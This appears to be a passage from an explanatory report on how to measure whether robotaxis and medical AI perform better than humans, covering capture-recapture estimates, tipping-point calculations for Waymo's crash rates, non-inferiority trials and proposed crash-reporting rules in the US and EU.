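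estimated total = (events on list A × events on list B) ÷ events on both lists

The reasoning is that if police records contain half of the injury crashes on a hospital's list, they probably contain about half of all injury crashes. This is true only if being on one list doesn't make a crash more likely to be on the other. Severe crashes break that rule because they tend to reach both the police and a hospital, as in this invented example:

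| Crashes | True number | Police list | Hospital list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 | 180 | 180 | 162 | 200 |
| Minor | 800 | 320 | 160 | 64 | 800 |
| All together | 1,000 | 500 | 340 | 226 | 752 |

When all crashes are pooled, the method misses a quarter of them. The police appear to capture 66% of crashes when they actually capture 50%, so an underreporting adjustment based on this estimate would be too small and human drivers would look safer than they are. Calculating severe and minor crashes separately fixes the problem in this example, but in real data the lists may be linked in ways nobody has measured. Matching errors have the opposite effect, because the estimated total rises when an analyst fails to recognise the same crash on both lists.

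The method suits human crashes better than robotaxi crashes. News stories, complaints and lawsuits all count as notice under NHTSA's order, so almost any crash on an outside list would also be on the company's list. The formula would then estimate that almost no crashes were missing, even if there were many crashes that nobody outside the company knew about.

### The tipping-point calculation

If there is no second list, an evaluator can still use the first section's formula to ask how bad the recording would have to be to overturn the result. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77. The benchmark already includes an allowance for crashes that police missed, so the calculation treats the human record as complete. If Waymo's true rate were also 3.77, the share of its injury crashes on record would be:

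0.67 ÷ 3.77 = 0.18, or 18%

Over 271.3 million miles, that would mean about 1,023 injury crashes, with about 840 of them missing from the record. This is very hard to believe, because many of those crashes would have led to a police report, a claim or a news story. NHTSA says it checks such sources to make sure companies report what they should.

The calculation is more informative when it accounts for several errors at once. The table below repeats it with weaker human benchmarks from the earlier estimates for Waymo. The last column shows the results if Waymo recorded only 80% of its injury crashes.

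| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo capture rate that would make the true rates equal | Reduction if Waymo captured 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own | 3.77 | 18% | 78% |
| No allowance for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 26% | 67% |
| No injuries linked to alcohol or distraction | 2.36 | 28% | 65% |
| Both changes | 1.60 | 42% | 48% |

Even in the last row, Waymo would have to be missing more than half of its injury crashes for the two rates to be equal.

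A tipping point gives readers one number to argue about, but it does not show the true capture rate. Anyone who doubts the result has to explain how the capture rate could be as low as the tipping point.

### Randomised and non-inferiority trials

A trial is the best design when researchers can randomly assign who gets the AI and follow both groups in the same way, and when failures are common enough to count. Most trials test whether a new method is better, but automation is often justified because it is cheaper or faster. The question is then whether it is too much worse. A non-inferiority trial addresses this by testing whether the AI's failure rate exceeds the human rate by more than a margin set in advance.

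A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that an AI performs as well as doctors. Suppose doctors miss a disease in 20 of 1,000 patients and an AI misses it in 22 of another 1,000. The difference isn't significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 fewer misses per 1,000 to 15 more. A small trial can easily fail to detect that an AI misses the disease in far more patients.

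To set the margin, researchers first estimate how much good the current method does, because an AI that lost all of that benefit would be worthless. If 60 patients in 1,000 would go undiagnosed without a doctor and 20 do with one, the doctors' benefit is 40 extra diagnoses. The researchers then decide how much of that benefit they could give up in return for lower cost or shorter waits. A margin of 5 extra missed diagnoses would keep at least 35 of the 40. Deciding how much to give up is a value judgement, and patients should have a say in it.

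The margin also determines the size of the trial. If the AI and the doctors are equally good, a trial with a margin of 5 per 1,000 needs about 12,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of success. Halving the margin quadruples that number. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer a wide margin, so readers should check how the researchers justified the margin they chose.

Incomplete records can let an AI pass a comparison it should fail. If the records leave out half of the failures on both sides, the ratio of the two failure rates stays the same, but the difference between them halves. For example, if doctors miss 20 patients per 1,000 and the AI misses 28, the gap of 8 is above the allowed margin. If follow-up finds only half of the misses in each group, the recorded figures are 10 and 14, and the gap of 4 is within the margin. A margin expressed as a ratio, like the 20% in the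 MASAI breast-screening trial, avoids this problem.

A trial can also mislead if it compares each new version of the software only with the last one. Suppose the first version misses 5 more patients per 1,000 than the doctors did, and each of the next three misses 5 more than the version before it. Every version could stay within the margin, yet the fourth would miss 20 more patients per 1,000 than the doctors. Trials should therefore keep using the original human baseline.

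A randomized trial could compare robotaxis with human drivers on common outcomes. A ride-hailing company that uses both could assign trips at random and fit the same cameras to all its cars. At the rates on Waymo's page, over 10 million miles each, the robotaxis would have about 7 injury crashes and the human drivers about 38, which is a clear difference. Deaths are too rare to compare in a trial of that size.

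Trials are impractical when companies update their software faster than researchers can collect results, or when the law requires a human to decide. The next best option is often to run the AI on the same cases as people without letting it affect decisions. Researchers should then find the correct answer in every case where the AI and the people disagree, and in a random sample of cases where they agree. Without that sample, researchers would miss the cases where both are wrong.

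### Reporting rules that would supply the data

Most of these methods need data that no company currently has to publish. NHTSA has declined to add mileage to its crash reports but says it can ask for mileage figures during an investigation. It plans to turn its crash-reporting order into a permanent regulation, which would reopen the question of whether to include mileage. OMB, the White House budget office, also lists a planned NHTSA rulemaking on how to assess automated vehicles, including measures to track their safety.

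Two bills in Congress would go further. Senator Markey's office (2026) announced the Senate version of the AV Safety Data Act in January, six months after the bill was introduced in the House. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the SELF DRIVE Act would create a national database of serious crashes and add mileage reports.

| Rule | Failures covered | Exposure reported | Status |
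|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's Standing General Order | Crashes above set thresholds | None | In force |
| California's new rules | Crashes, system failures, immobilised vehicles and, in testing, hard braking | Miles | Adopted April 2026 |
| AV Safety Data Act | Injuries and unplanned stops | Miles, every month | Bill |
| SELF DRIVE Act | Serious crashes | Miles, every quarter for at least five years | Bill |
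| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI | None | Start date depends on the system |

The SELF DRIVE Act would supply the missing denominator, but if its database replaced the present reports, minor crashes could go unrecorded. Losing them would make it much harder to detect faults early but would have little effect on comparisons of serious injuries. The AV Safety Data Act is better for recording failures without a crash because it covers stranded vehicles. Holland & Knight (2026) reported in June that the House committee responsible for vehicle safety had passed part of a transport bill without any major provisions on automated vehicles. Bills that do not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

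The proposal for the state's new rules in the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* also listed the notices that police issue when an automated vehicle breaks a traffic law. These would help document lapses such as illegal turns, but only if an officer sees them. The rules also allow driverless trucks of more than 10,000 pounds, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026), and those will need to be compared with professional truck drivers.

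Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, such as deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights. Providers normally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, or 10 days for a death. This duty leaves large gaps in the data needed to compare AI with people. It does not apply to cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle-approval law. For medical devices, it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already requires injury reports. It also does not require a record of how often people used the system.

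The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. Since Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, the delay would in practice postpone most of the reports too.

Medicine relies more on standards for publishing studies. Researchers following CONSORT-AI (2020), the standard for randomised trials, describe how staff used the AI, what happened to unusable inputs and what kinds of errors occurred. STARD-AI (2025) is a similar standard for studies of diagnostic accuracy. These standards address the poor documentation that Wei and colleagues found in human baselines, but they apply to individual studies, so they provide no data on the thousands of hospitals that never publish one.

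None of these rules improves the record of human performance. Nobody could make every driver or doctor log every mistake, but a good sample would be enough. The US health department's inspector general measured hospitals' capture rate by reviewing a sample of patient records. Road-safety agencies could do the same with recorders in a few thousand volunteers' cars.

### Objections to fuller records

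The first objection is that reporting takes too much time. NHTSA estimates that companies spend 19,208 hours a year on its crash reports, at about two hours per report. If each of the 67 companies it expects to report automated-driving crashes also spent two hours a month reporting mileage, that would add 1,608 hours, or 8%. Even this may be too high, because companies with automated fleets already know how far their vehicles travel. The objection is stronger for near misses, which are far more numerous than crashes and harder to define, but reporting a random sample of them would take much less time than a full count.

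Companies also argue that detailed data would reveal trade secrets. Precise routes could show competitors where a company is about to expand, and could expose passengers' movements. Publishing mileage totals for small areas avoids most of this, and Waymo has done so since late 2024. For more sensitive data, companies can use an intermediary. In a partnership called PARTS, carmakers that account for nearly 70% of the US market use MITRE, a non-profit organisation, to share data on driver assistance with the government. Scanlon and colleagues report that PARTS has published results while protecting the companies' identities and intellectual property. Companies can use either approach without redacting their accounts of crashes, a practice Consumer Reports objects to.

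The most serious objection to these rules is that they require stricter record-keeping for machines than for people. A motorist can scrape a bollard without reporting it, while a robotaxi company may have to file a federal report. If the public sees only the robotaxi reports, it may reject a technology that would save lives. In 2024, 39,345 people died on US roads, about 108 a day.

Agencies still have good reason to require the stricter record. A software fault can affect thousands of cars, while a driver's bad habit affects only one, and early reports of minor crashes may reveal the fault before anyone dies. Researchers can also cut a detailed record down to match a sparse one, but they can't add crashes that nobody recorded. The objection does apply to how agencies publish the data. NHTSA could publish its full list alongside the mileage and a count of the crashes that would have met the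 usual standard for a police report. Companies would then have less reason to complain about the longer list or to avoid collecting the data behind it.
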